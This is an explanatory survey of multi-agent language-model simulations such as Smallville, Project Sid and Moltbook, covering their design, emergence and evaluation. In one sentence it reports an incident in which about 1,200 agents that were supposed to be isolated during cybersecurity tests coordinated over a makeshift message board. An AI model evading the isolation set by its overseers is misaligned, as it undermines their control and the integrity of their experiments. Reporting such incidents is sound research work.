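# Simulated societies of hundreds to thousands of language-model agents

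## What an agent society is, and what is asked of it

An agent society is a population of AI agents that can perceive and affect one another over time, without a fixed script for who does what. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots. Researchers began building such populations in 2023 with a virtual town of 25 agents, and have since put agents into Minecraft worlds, simulated economies and social networks. The largest is Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, which has more than two million members according to *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Observers have reported trades, tax laws, token economies and at least one religion in these populations. Such reports don't establish whether contact among the agents produced these patterns, or whether the group can do anything that its members could not do alone.

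### From a language model to an agent

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so everything it should take into account has to be in the prompt, its input text. An agent is a model plus a program around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out any action requested in it, and puts the result into the next prompt.

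*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's documentation. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model outputs a command to print the documentation file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message to the user instead.

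The prompt grows with every pass, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a Codex conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. An agent's memory therefore depends on what the harness is built to store, shorten and put back into the prompt. Agents in simulated towns have more elaborate memories, with records that the harness searches and condenses into general reflections.

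The same loop works outside coding, for example in a simulated village instead of a command line. An action might then be "plant wheat", and the observation would describe what happened next. One base model usually drives all the villagers, in which case they differ only in their prompts, their memories and the randomness in the model's choice of words. A thousand agents may therefore all share the same habits.

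### How agents come to share a world

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a software library that provides the link needed to connect the loops. This link is a special agent called the Game Master, a name taken from tabletop role-playing games. A player agent states an intention in plain English, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The Game Master decides what happens, updates the state of the world, resolves conflicts between agents' actions and sends each agent a description of what it can observe. It also tracks the quantities relevant to the experiment. If money is one of them, the Game Master can tell an agent that tries to spend more than it has that the action is invalid.

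Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, write the arrangement in a general form, for $N$ agents at time step $t$. A visibility mechanism determines what each agent $i$ observes, $o_t^i$. A scheduler picks the agents whose turn it is. Each of those then acts:

$$a_t^i \sim P_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i, m_t^i; \ell_i)$$

Here $m_t^i$ is the agent's mental state, including its memory, and $\ell_i$ is its language model's configuration (the model, prompt and tools). The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently on a second run. After the agents act, their mental states update, and a transition rule determines the next state of the world from the current state and all the agents' actions.

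The language model is used mainly at the action step. The designer supplies most of the rest, which can greatly affect the results. OASIS, a simulator of social media for up to a million agents, has a recommender system that selects which posts an agent sees and a clock that wakes agents up. If a rumour spreads there, the recommender may have contributed as much as the agents. Population size can also be misleading because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, not all agents in OASIS are active all the time and not every action involves a call to a language model.

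Designers disagree about how much to leave to the model. In what Li and Tao call dialogue-first designs, agents do nearly everything through conversation. This is flexible, but it makes it unclear whether an action has happened or has only been described, such as whether the village has a bridge once an agent writes that it has built one. Rule-mediated designs accept only actions with defined consequences. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes this approach, leaving strategic choices such as investment and regulation to language models while written rules govern the market and scoring. The risk of rule-mediated designs is that agents become what Li and Tao call "narrative wrappers" around an outcome the designer had largely settled beforehand.

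### Older models and task teams

Populations of artificial agents are much older than language models. In an agent-based model, each simulated individual follows rules written by a researcher, often simple if-then statements, and the researcher observes the collective result. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. They illustrate it with a flock of starlings, which moves together without a leader because each bird responds to its neighbours. Programmers in the 1980s found that they could reproduce this movement by modelling each bird.

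Such rules capture little of human psychology, but anyone can read them, change one and run the model again. But reproducing a pattern shows only that the rules can produce it, since other rules might too. A language model replaces these rules with billions of parameters. Agents can then argue, remember and misunderstand each other in ordinary language, but nobody can say exactly why a given agent acted as it did. Larooij and Törnberg expect this to worsen the field's long-standing difficulty in checking models against the real world.

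A more important difference for claims of emergence is that the rule-followers had no background knowledge, while a language model has been trained on a large amount of text about farmers, guilds, taxes and churches before the simulation starts.

Task teams also differ from societies in that a designer decides who does what. In MetaGPT, which simulates a software company, a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. ChatDev also divides the work into design, coding and testing, which agents carry out in a chain of short two-agent conversations. The agents cooperate because the program passes each one's output to the next.

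Van Duijn and colleagues treat the contrast as one of degree, with AgentVerse as a borderline case. AgentVerse assigns its agents expert roles and four stages of work, yet some agents volunteered help and others gave in to their peers' criticism. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) is close to the opposite end. It studies whether agents take on distinct roles when their prompts are two lines long and don't tell them how to behave.

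### Three uses

People build agent societies to simulate humans, to study agents as a population in its own right, or to get work done. People often quote a result obtained for one purpose as if it served another.

When agents stand in for voters or city dwellers, the simulation's results have to match what people would do. Researchers have used AgentSociety, a simulated city of more than 10,000 agents, to simulate universal basic income and the impact of a hurricane. Convincing dialogue is weak evidence of such a match because, as Li and Tao put it, an agent can stay in character and still embody the wrong decision process.

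Agents don't need to resemble people if the aim is to learn what agents themselves do. Li and colleagues, for example, placed test posts disguised as ordinary ones on Moltbook and recorded the response. The question about such a finding is whether it holds for other models and platforms.

An agent society built to do work is judged by its output and what that output costs. It could write good software even if it were quite unlike any human group, and a simulated town whose residents gossip believably may be useless for that task.

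*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports from earlier reviews that language-model agents tend to drift toward an "average persona". Whether this is a problem depends on the society's purpose. In a simulated electorate it is a defect, because it erases the disagreements under study. For researchers studying how agent populations behave, it is a finding. In a research team, it depends on what the agents agree about. A shared file format helps everyone, but a hundred agents working on the same idea waste most of their computing time.

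### Ten farmers

Suppose thirty agents start in a simulated village with fields and a mine, and after a week ten of them farm. Perhaps they were prompted to farm, either directly or with a hint that the village must not go hungry. Perhaps the base model picks farming about a third of the time whenever a prompt mentions a village, regardless of the other agents. Or perhaps the ten saw others mining and started farming because nobody was growing food.

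A group pattern is emergent if no prompt, role or rule in the setup specified it. That rules out farmers who acted on a prompt. Farming out of the base model's habit is harder to classify, because nobody wrote it into the setup, but the total is just the sum of ten separate choices and doesn't depend on interaction between the agents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a thin line between emergence and retrieval, because agents that converge on a norm may have worked it out among themselves or reproduced it from their training text. Only the farmers who responded to the miners are a clear case of emergence.

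Control runs can tell these apart. An ablation is a run with one component removed. If the farmers disappear when the hint about hunger is removed, the hint had produced them. An isolated baseline runs the same number of agents without contact, here thirty agents each alone in its own copy of the village. If about ten still farm, there is no evidence yet that contact had an effect. If hardly any do, another ablation can narrow down the cause, for instance by letting the agents talk but hiding their occupations from one another.

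Averages are not enough for this, because if each isolated agent picks farming with probability one third, the expected number of farmers is ten, the same as in the village. Independent choices give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 2.6$, so roughly one run in three ends with fewer than eight farmers or more than twelve. Agents that respond to a shortage of farmers would keep the count closer to ten. It takes many runs to see this difference in spread, and Li and Tao complain that much of the literature offers a few selected transcripts instead.

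Researchers also need to check that isolated agents really are isolated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board.

A real experiment of this kind comes from Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to hit a hidden target. They cannot communicate, do not know how many they are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all of them correct in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to differ. One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group as a whole carries information that its members, taken singly,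 do not:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's total error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess lies from an equal share of the target. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's error carries more information about its own next value than the sum of what each member's deviation carries separately. The measure can miss real coordination because it subtracts shared information once for each agent that has it. Riedl therefore added other measures and compared the results with data in which the agents' identities or timing had been shuffled.

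Groups with plain instructions showed joint dynamics but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable individual differences, but these complemented each other in reaching the target only when the prompt also told agents to think about what the others might do. No prompt assigned any agent the role of high or low guesser, so the division of labour was emergent by the definition above. Still, adding one instruction produced it, so a report of emergence is harder to judge if it omits the prompts.

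### When a group is more than its best member

Riedl did not try to show that ten agents outdo one. For that Li and colleagues use a definition of collective intelligence. Let $f_i(x)$ be the result of agent $i$ working alone on task $x$, and $g$ the result of the group under an interaction structure $\mathcal{I}$. The group is collectively intelligent when

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x).$$

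The group must outperform its best member. Suppose ten agents take a test of 100 problems, and the average agent solves 45 while the best solves 60. If they confer and solve 55, conferring has helped most of them, but the best agent would have done better alone. Li and colleagues also require that no one has set a hierarchy or protocol for the interaction in advance. A team like MetaGPT could therefore outperform its best member and still not meet their full definition.

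Now suppose the ten agents work separately and solve different problems, 80 between them, with a reliable checker to pick out the right answers. The pool beats the best member's total of 60, though no agent has seen another's work. On any single problem the pool only equals its best member, so the inequality holds for the total but not problem by problem. Because isolated agents already solve 80, agents in contact must solve more than that to show that contact helps. Ten agents also use about ten times the computing of one, and van Duijn and colleagues ask for matched budgets before anyone credits a gain to collaboration.

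### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of fast AI progress often assume that many copies of a model can work together as one research organization. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at running costs similar to today's, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the leading lab becomes a corporation of AIs managed by a shrinking number of humans.

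A headcount in the millions measures how much labour is available, but not how much of it contributes to progress. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort, and research that is hard to split into parallel parts, among the frictions that could slow progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how growth models calculate AI labour as computing power times efficiency, then discount it for "stepping on toes", the loss when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or fail to coordinate. This discount comes from economic models of human researchers, so it may understate the loss among agents that share a base model.

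## 2023: a town of 25 agents

In April 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google released *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper about Smallville, a virtual town whose 25 residents were all agents. The researchers wanted characters that viewers would find believable over days, not only in a single reply. Game designers usually script such behaviour by hand, so a party in a game requires scripts for tens of characters. In Smallville, the researchers gave one agent the wish to throw a party, and the program generated the rest.

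The town has houses, a cafe, a bar, a park, a college dorm and some shops. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT drives every resident. At the start, the residents differ in the one-paragraph biography that the researchers wrote for each. In his biography, John Lin runs the pharmacy, loves his family, has a son who studies music theory, and likes to discuss local politics with his friend Tom Moreno. The program splits each biography into phrases and stores each phrase as a memory.

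At each time step, an agent outputs a sentence about what it is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", and the program turns this into movement on the map. The program also asks the language model how the action affects objects. If Isabella is making espresso, for example, the program changes the state of the cafe's coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Each agent then receives a description of what is within its visual range.

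### The memory stream

Two simulated days produce far more text than GPT-3.5 could take in at once. Summarizing all of it didn't work well either. Isabella, working from such a summary, gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness when asked what she was passionate about. Park and colleagues therefore keep everything an agent perceives in one long list, the memory stream, and put only a small part of it into each prompt. Each entry contains a text, the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it.

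To choose entries, the program scores every memory against the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved. The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is created, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into vectors that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them. It rescales all three quantities to between 0 and 1, and the researchers set each weight to 1. The top-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt.

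The decay is slow. A memory that has not been retrieved for two game days keeps about 79% of its raw recency score. Rescaling then widens the differences by giving the least recently retrieved memory a 0 and the most recently retrieved a 1. Retrieving a memory restarts its decay, so an agent that keeps talking about a party will keep the party near the top of its list.

### Reflection and planning

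Agents that relied only on raw observations made shallow judgements. When the researchers asked one such agent, a student named Klaus Mueller, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, general conclusions that the model draws from an agent's memories.

The program starts a round of reflection when the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks for three questions those memories could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves memories for each question, including older reflections, and asks the model for insights and the numbers of the memories that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The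 program stores these insights in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who also does research.

Without a plan, a model that picks the most plausible action for each moment would have Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. To prevent this, the model drafts each agent's day every morning in five to eight broad chunks, using the agent's description and a summary of the day before. It then breaks these into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans also go into the memory stream, and agents can revise them partway through the day.

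One example from the paper shows the whole cycle. At 4:56 pm on 13 February, John Lin is home early and sees his son Eddy taking a short walk. The program stores this observation and searches John's memory twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results, which are that Eddy is working on a composition for his class and likes to walk in the garden when he thinks about music. The program then gives the model this summary, the time and the observation, and prompts it to decide whether John should react. The model's answer is that he could ask about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan from that minute on and generates his opening line, "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" The program treats this line as a new event for Eddy and searches his memories of John before it generates a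 reply.

Later simulations have not always needed such a complex system. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five agents compete for energy using only a plain log of their last ten rounds as memory. Smallville is more open-ended, and an agent there may need to recall on the second evening something it heard on the first morning.

### Testing the parts

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing agents at the end of a two-day simulation. The 25 questions covered five subjects: the agent's identity, memories, plans, reactions to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and reflections. The full agent and three ablated versions that could not use some or all of the memory stream answered the questions. As a human comparison, crowdworkers watched a replay of the agent's life and wrote answers in character. Another 100 people then ranked the answers by believability.

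The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system developed for video-game players. The full design scored 29.89, compared with 26.88 without reflections and 25.64 without reflections or plans. The crowdworkers scored 22.95 and the version with no memory stream scored 21.21, but the difference between these last two was not statistically significant.

Each part of the design thus made the answers more believable, but the size of the benefit is harder to state. The paper reports a difference of eight standard deviations between the full design and the version without memory. In TrueSkill, however, the standard deviation measures the system's uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more comparisons come in, rather than the spread of quality among answers. The authors also acknowledge that the crowdworkers were not a demanding standard.

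More important for a study of societies, the ablations took place only in the interviews. All versions drew on memories that full agents had built up, and nobody reran the town without reflections or plans. We therefore can't infer from the ranking whether a town of simpler agents would have managed to hold a party.

The interviews also revealed odd memory failures. Tom recalled that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the 18th-century economist of the same name. She could not have learned this in Smallville, so it must have come from the model's training text.

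### An election and a party

For the town-wide test, the researchers let all 25 agents interact for two game days and tracked how two pieces of news spread. At the start, only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she was planning a party at Hobbs Cafe. At the end, the researchers asked every agent whether it knew about each. They accepted a "yes" only if they could find the conversation in which the agent had heard the news.

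| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew of Sam's candidacy | 1 (4%) | 8 (32%) |
| Agents who knew of the party | 1 (4%) | 13 (52%) |
| Density of acquaintance | 0.167 | 0.74 |

Density here is the share of all possible pairs in which each agent knows of the other:

$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

$|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of acquainted pairs. Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs, so the number of acquainted pairs rose from about 50 to 222. Acquaintance is a weak test of a relationship, since an agent only had to know who the other was. Of the 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) were invented. None of the agents who claimed to know about the party or the candidacy had made it up.

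Twelve agents besides Isabella heard about the party, and five of them came. When interviewed, three of the other seven said they had other commitments. One of these, a painter named Rajiv, said he was too busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but hadn't planned to go.

The spread of news is better evidence of interaction than most reports of emergence offer. An agent with no contact could only have known about the party by guessing, and the researchers traced each agent's claim to know about it to a conversation. The isolated baseline described in the ten farmers example is known in advance here to be close to zero.

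### What the researchers supplied

Park and colleagues specified both starting points in advance, so neither was emergent. They gave Isabella the intention to hold a party, with its date, hours and place, and they gave Sam his candidacy. They also wrote into Maria's biography that she had a crush on Klaus. The biographies gave the agents a social network through which news could spread, including two friends who like to discuss local politics.

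No prompt specified who would tell whom or who would turn up. Isabella invited customers as she met them and asked Maria to help decorate the cafe, and Maria invited Klaus. These steps are emergent by the definition used so far, although a model trained on many stories about Valentine's Day could easily draw them from those stories.

Whenever one agent notices another, the program also prompts the model for how the first agent should react, which encourages conversation. This design choice can change the results. *Infected Smallville* (2025) reused the town and the party to study how agents behave under the threat of disease, but replaced the original procedure for starting conversations because that procedure often left out critical information.

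A re-creation of the party suggests that its reach depended on how many contacts each agent had. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) asked DeepSeek, a newer model, whether an agent would pass on the invitation and whether it would attend. The study fitted two probability curves to the answers, then used them to simulate the spread over an acquaintance network of 25 agents. With about six contacts per agent, 11.4 agents heard of the party and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 and 5. The news reached about 7 agents with four contacts each, about 19 with ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone.

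Two fitted curves, with no reflections or daily plans, came close to Smallville's figure of 13. The paper doesn't claim to reproduce the figure exactly, because Smallville's real network wasn't available. But the result suggests that the figure depended a lot on who met whom, and the map, biographies and daily routines shaped those meetings in Smallville.

### One run, two days, thousands of dollars

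All the town-wide numbers come from one simulation, which took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. Even at $2,000, it would have cost $40 per agent per simulated day. Repeating the run twenty times, or extending it to a month, would have been a serious expense for a university group.

Adding residents also raises the cost per agent. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which aimed to reduce how much text the design uses, notes that agents in the 25-person town interact more often as the population becomes denser. Each encounter can set off memory searches, a decision about whether to react and a conversation. There are 3 possible pairs among three agents, 300 among 25 and 499,500 among 1,000, though most of those 499,500 pairs would never meet if the map grew too.

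The cost of running agents has since fallen considerably. The Decoder's *Aivilization experiment lets over 22000 AI agents model what future societies could* reports a running cost of $2 per agent per month, a figure from the university behind the project. The two systems differ too much for an exact comparison, but cost alone no longer limits a town to 25 agents.

The lack of repeats matters because a party can fail in many ways. *AgentDynEx* (2025) describes seven attempts, in a different framework, to have a small group of agents organize a surprise party for a friend. One succeeded, and in five of the six failures the agents kept planning but the party never took place. In the sixth, they kept getting distracted by things like birds and clouds. Smallville's agents may be far more reliable, but a single success can't establish that.

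Smaller populations made repeated runs practical early on. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) simulated an activity fair three times with eight agents, one of whom wanted to start an anime club and another a soccer club, and interviewed the agents before and after each run. Before the fair, five agents gave consistent answers about their preferred club across all three runs, but for many agents these preferences became less fixed during the fair. Repeating the simulation helped distinguish an agent's stable preferences from chance results in a single run.

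### From a party to a civilization

Many readers were more interested in what a bigger town might do than in the party. In *Moore Is Different*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter wondered whether hundreds of thousands or millions of such agents could model the social dynamics of human civilizations. The start-up Altera soon built larger populations in Minecraft. *What is Project Sid?* lists democracy, social hierarchies, an economy and religion among the subjects the company investigated, and reports phenomena that were "never seen before" with just a few agents.

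Park reasoned in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) that "if you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." Park wanted to use large groups of agents to test online communities and pandemic measures before they affected real people. This led to agents based on interviews with about 1,000 real people, and to a company, Simile. According to Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park hopes the company will build a "CERN of human society" that could model events such as bank runs.

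Smallville gives reason to doubt that believable individual agents make a believable society. Its agents were unusually polite and cooperative, probably because developers train chatbots to be helpful. Other residents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even when the ideas didn't fit her character. Over time, her interests shifted toward theirs. Each of her friendly replies might look believable on its own, but a town whose residents rarely refuse suggestions will not behave like a human one.

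The paper contains even less evidence about institutions, the standing rules and bodies that shape what agents can do or gain. Agents discussed Sam's candidacy, but the simulation ended without a vote. The shops closed at around 5 pm, but agents sometimes entered later because nothing in their world stopped them. Some also entered a one-person dorm bathroom while it was occupied. Park and colleagues proposed fixing such errors by adding the norms to the descriptions of the places, for instance calling the room a "one-person bathroom".

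## 2024: Minecraft worlds with up to a thousand agents

Altera announced agents that voted, traded and spread a religion about a year and a half after Smallville, whose simulation ended before anyone could vote for Sam. The company ran them in Minecraft, a video game in which players mine blocks, craft tools and build in an open world. In its launch post, quoted by Dataconomy (2024), it promised "the first simulations of 1000+ truly autonomous agents". According to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, the company also said in its launch video that the agents had collected 32% of all the items in the game, and that the most active trader was a priest who bribed townsfolk to convert.

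The technical report that followed, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), describes separate experiments, most of them far smaller than the launch suggested.

| Experiment | Agents | Length | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items | 25, kept apart | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Collecting items, longer | 49, kept apart | 4 hours | 1 plotted, repeats similar |
| Relationships | 50 | over 4 hours | 1 per condition |
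| Roles | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per condition |
| Taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition |
| Memes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 |

Altera ran worlds with more than 1,000 agents, but these runs overloaded the Minecraft server, and some agents stopped responding at times. Ahn and colleagues therefore left them out of their analysis.

### PIANO

A Smallville agent works through its steps one after another, so in a live game it can't react to an attack or answer a player while it's planning. Altera's design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules at once, each at its own speed. Reflexes use small, fast neural networks, while goal generation can run more slowly. Other modules handle memory, speech, the agent's skills in the game and its impressions of other agents. All ten modules read from and write to a shared record called the Agent State.

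Modules that run in parallel can contradict one another. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module outputs "Sure thing!", but her action module makes her go exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Generating both the words and the action in a single call to the language model could avoid this. Ahn and colleagues argue that this approach stops working once an agent also has to control its gaze, its face and each of its limbs.

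In PIANO, a single module, the cognitive controller, instead makes all high-level decisions. A bottleneck passes it only a small part of the Agent State. If the controller decides that Abby will give Bob the pickaxe, for example, the program broadcasts this decision to the other modules. Abby's speech and actions are both based on it, so her answer should match what she does next.

The bottleneck also lets the designers choose what reaches the controller. For instance, they can make agents sociable by always letting social information through. In an interview, Mitchell's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025), Altera's chief executive Robert Yang describes a boredom drive that works this way. A number rises steadily but drops whenever a language model judges that something interesting has happened. When the number crosses a threshold, the controller receives the message "You feel bored."

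Altera never tested the controller by removing it. The report's baseline keeps only the controller, memory and skill execution, so the experiments can show what some of the other modules add, but not whether the bottleneck and broadcast keep agents consistent. That claim rests on the argument for the design and on Yang's impression that players were delighted when an agent promised an item and then handed it over.

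### 320 items

Ahn and colleagues first checked that single agents could make progress in the game. The usual measure is how many different items an agent acquires, because advanced items depend on simpler ones. For example, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron smelted in a furnace.

The researchers placed 25 agents too far apart to interact, gave them nothing to start with and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes the agents had 17 different items on average. Some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, depending largely on where they started. Agents did worse without the action awareness module, which compares what an agent expected to happen with what happened.

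The launch video's 32% matches a longer version of this test, in which 49 agents under the same conditions collected about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items between them over four hours. The setup was meant to keep the agents apart, so the 320 items are a pooled total from 49 separate explorers. CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* nevertheless suggested that the figure "potentially demonstrates the advantages of multi-agent collaboration". The video's claim of five times more items than any individual agent had collected compares this pooled total with a single agent's.

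In effect, Altera ran a baseline of isolated agents without a group to compare it with. Evidence of cooperation would have required another 49 agents that could talk and trade, and that found more than 320 items. There is some reason to doubt that they would have. Altera wrote in its introduction to the project that agents advanced through the game's technology most efficiently when they communicated less and focused on their own goals. However, agents that were too focused on those goals failed at tasks that required cooperation.

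Even the comparison between individual agents is uncertain. Ahn and colleagues' best agents collected more items than those of Voyager, a 2023 system for playing Minecraft with a language model. But Voyager's agents received information about more of the surrounding blocks and kept their belongings when they died, and its developers measured progress per prompt instead of per minute. Altera's results also depended on GPT-4o, the newest base model it tried, and older models couldn't match them.

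### Who likes whom

The researchers ran two small tests of the social awareness module, repeating the first four times and the second six times. In the first, three characters chatted with an agent in a closed room, and one of them, Lila, went from affection to annoyance and back. The agent's impression of her followed these changes only when it had the module. In the second, a chef with a limited supply of food gave most of it to the characters he believed liked him best.

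They then placed 50 agents with different personalities in a Minecraft world for more than four hours, or 12 game days. A language model rated each agent's likeability twice, first from the traits in its prompt and then from what other agents had recorded about it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.81 among agents that at least five others had formed a view of. Without the social module, the correlation was 0.62.

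The module had a larger effect on how strongly agents distinguished likeable from unlikeable neighbours. If two agents' traits differed by five points on the ten-point scale, other agents' impressions of them differed by about 1.9 points with the module and 0.8 without it. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the shared judgements could come from gossip or from many separate impressions averaging out. The second explanation could hold even if the agents each met the same neighbour and never discussed them.

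### Roles in villages of thirty

The specialization experiment comes closest to the case of the ten farmers. Thirty agents started in the same village with identical personalities and a shared goal of surviving and creating an efficient community. Each condition had three 20-minute runs. Every five to ten seconds, the program gave each agent's language model a summary of what the other agents were doing and had it decide whether to change the agent's subgoal.

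The agents came to pursue different goals and mostly stuck to them. There were farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, so that agents could no longer form profiles of one another, the roles became much more alike and kept changing. The researchers measured variety with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r$$

Here $p_r$ is the share of agents in role $r$. If all thirty agents farm, $H$ is zero, and it is highest when they divide evenly among the roles.

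No prompt told any agent which role to take, and the variety of roles largely disappeared when agents could no longer see what the others were doing. The division of labour was therefore emergent by the definition used so far. This is the best evidence of emergence in Project Sid, although the setup contributed more to the result than it appears to.

The prompt told agents to keep their current subgoal unless they had accomplished it, which largely explains why roles lasted. It also told them not to become builders, because Altera's agents were poor at building. The agents' memories included farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ores, which was in effect a list of possible occupations. Roles also varied with the common goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages told to create a military society, and curators and collectors only in those told to create an artistic one.

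The ablation also does not show why the roles differed. The thirty agents had the same traits, goal and memories of the village, so without summaries of their neighbours their prompts were nearly identical and would tend to produce similar answers. The summaries may have helped agents notice that nobody was mining, or they may just have made the prompts different enough for the answers to vary. A control run with irrelevant differences between the prompts could have separated these explanations.

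GPT-4o assigned the role labels after the run, using five consecutive subgoals at a time. Agents produced a subgoal every five to ten seconds, so each label was based on less than a minute of activity. Some labels were debatable. GPT-4o called one agent an engineer because it kept planning an automated farm, and Ahn and colleagues concede that "farmer" would also have fitted. They checked the labels against behaviour and found that farmers gathered seeds, artists picked flowers and guards crafted fences. They didn't measure whether a village with specialists produced more food or tools than one without.

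*Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) tested joint work more directly, with Minecraft tasks such as cooking and construction. It reports that even strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, struggled to place more than 40% of the blocks in a construction task. All the models had trouble with complicated tasks for four or five agents, so agents that can choose different jobs may still be unable to combine their work.

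Agents have specialized in newer systems too. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents divided labour without a central coordinator assigning the work. A measure of how firmly they had settled into this division levelled off at 0.972 when all agents had the same skills and at 0.985 when their skills complemented each other.

Agents have also become much better at the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. Their instructions let them decide how to share the work. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour in the chat, and another replied with a different plan within a minute. Soon one agent was scouting for food, one mining diamonds, one making tools and one preparing a portal.

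The agents settled on these roles through open negotiation, and the team won, but this was a single run with no comparison to one agent playing alone. Faldor and colleagues also cite a project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools had already killed the dragon on a harder setting. The team's win therefore does not prove that the game requires four players.

### A tax and a vote

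For their experiment on laws, Ahn and colleagues built a democracy of 29 agents. Twenty-five were constituents, who paid taxes and voted. Three were influencers, who argued either for or against taxation, and one was an election manager, who lived far from the others. The constitution set a tax of 20%, which agents paid by depositing part of their belongings in a community chest.

Each run lasted 20 minutes. Every two minutes, the program signalled the start of a tax season, in which agents had 20 seconds to pay. After five minutes, constituents and influencers gave feedback on the constitution. The election manager turned this feedback into proposed amendments, the constituents voted on them, and at the ten-minute mark every agent received the new constitution. Five more tax seasons followed.

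Before the vote, constituents paid about 20% in tax, whether the influencers were for or against taxes. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Across four runs per condition, payments fell with anti-tax influencers and rose with pro-tax ones.

In one set of control runs, the researchers froze the constitution so that feedback and votes couldn't change it. Payments stayed at the same level even when influencers campaigned among the taxpayers. The amount constituents paid depended on the text of the law in their prompts. A second set kept the amendments but removed the agents' social, goal and grounding modules. Payments rose after the vote in both conditions, so the anti-tax campaign no longer had its effect.

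Together, these controls are fair evidence that a few agents influenced, through a vote, what the others did. The content of the new law is weaker evidence of persuasion. The anti-tax influencers' prompt included the statement that the rate "should be around 5-10%", and the constitution ended up with this rate. The influencers may have persuaded constituents to ask for it, but they also submitted feedback themselves, so the election manager could have copied the number directly from them.

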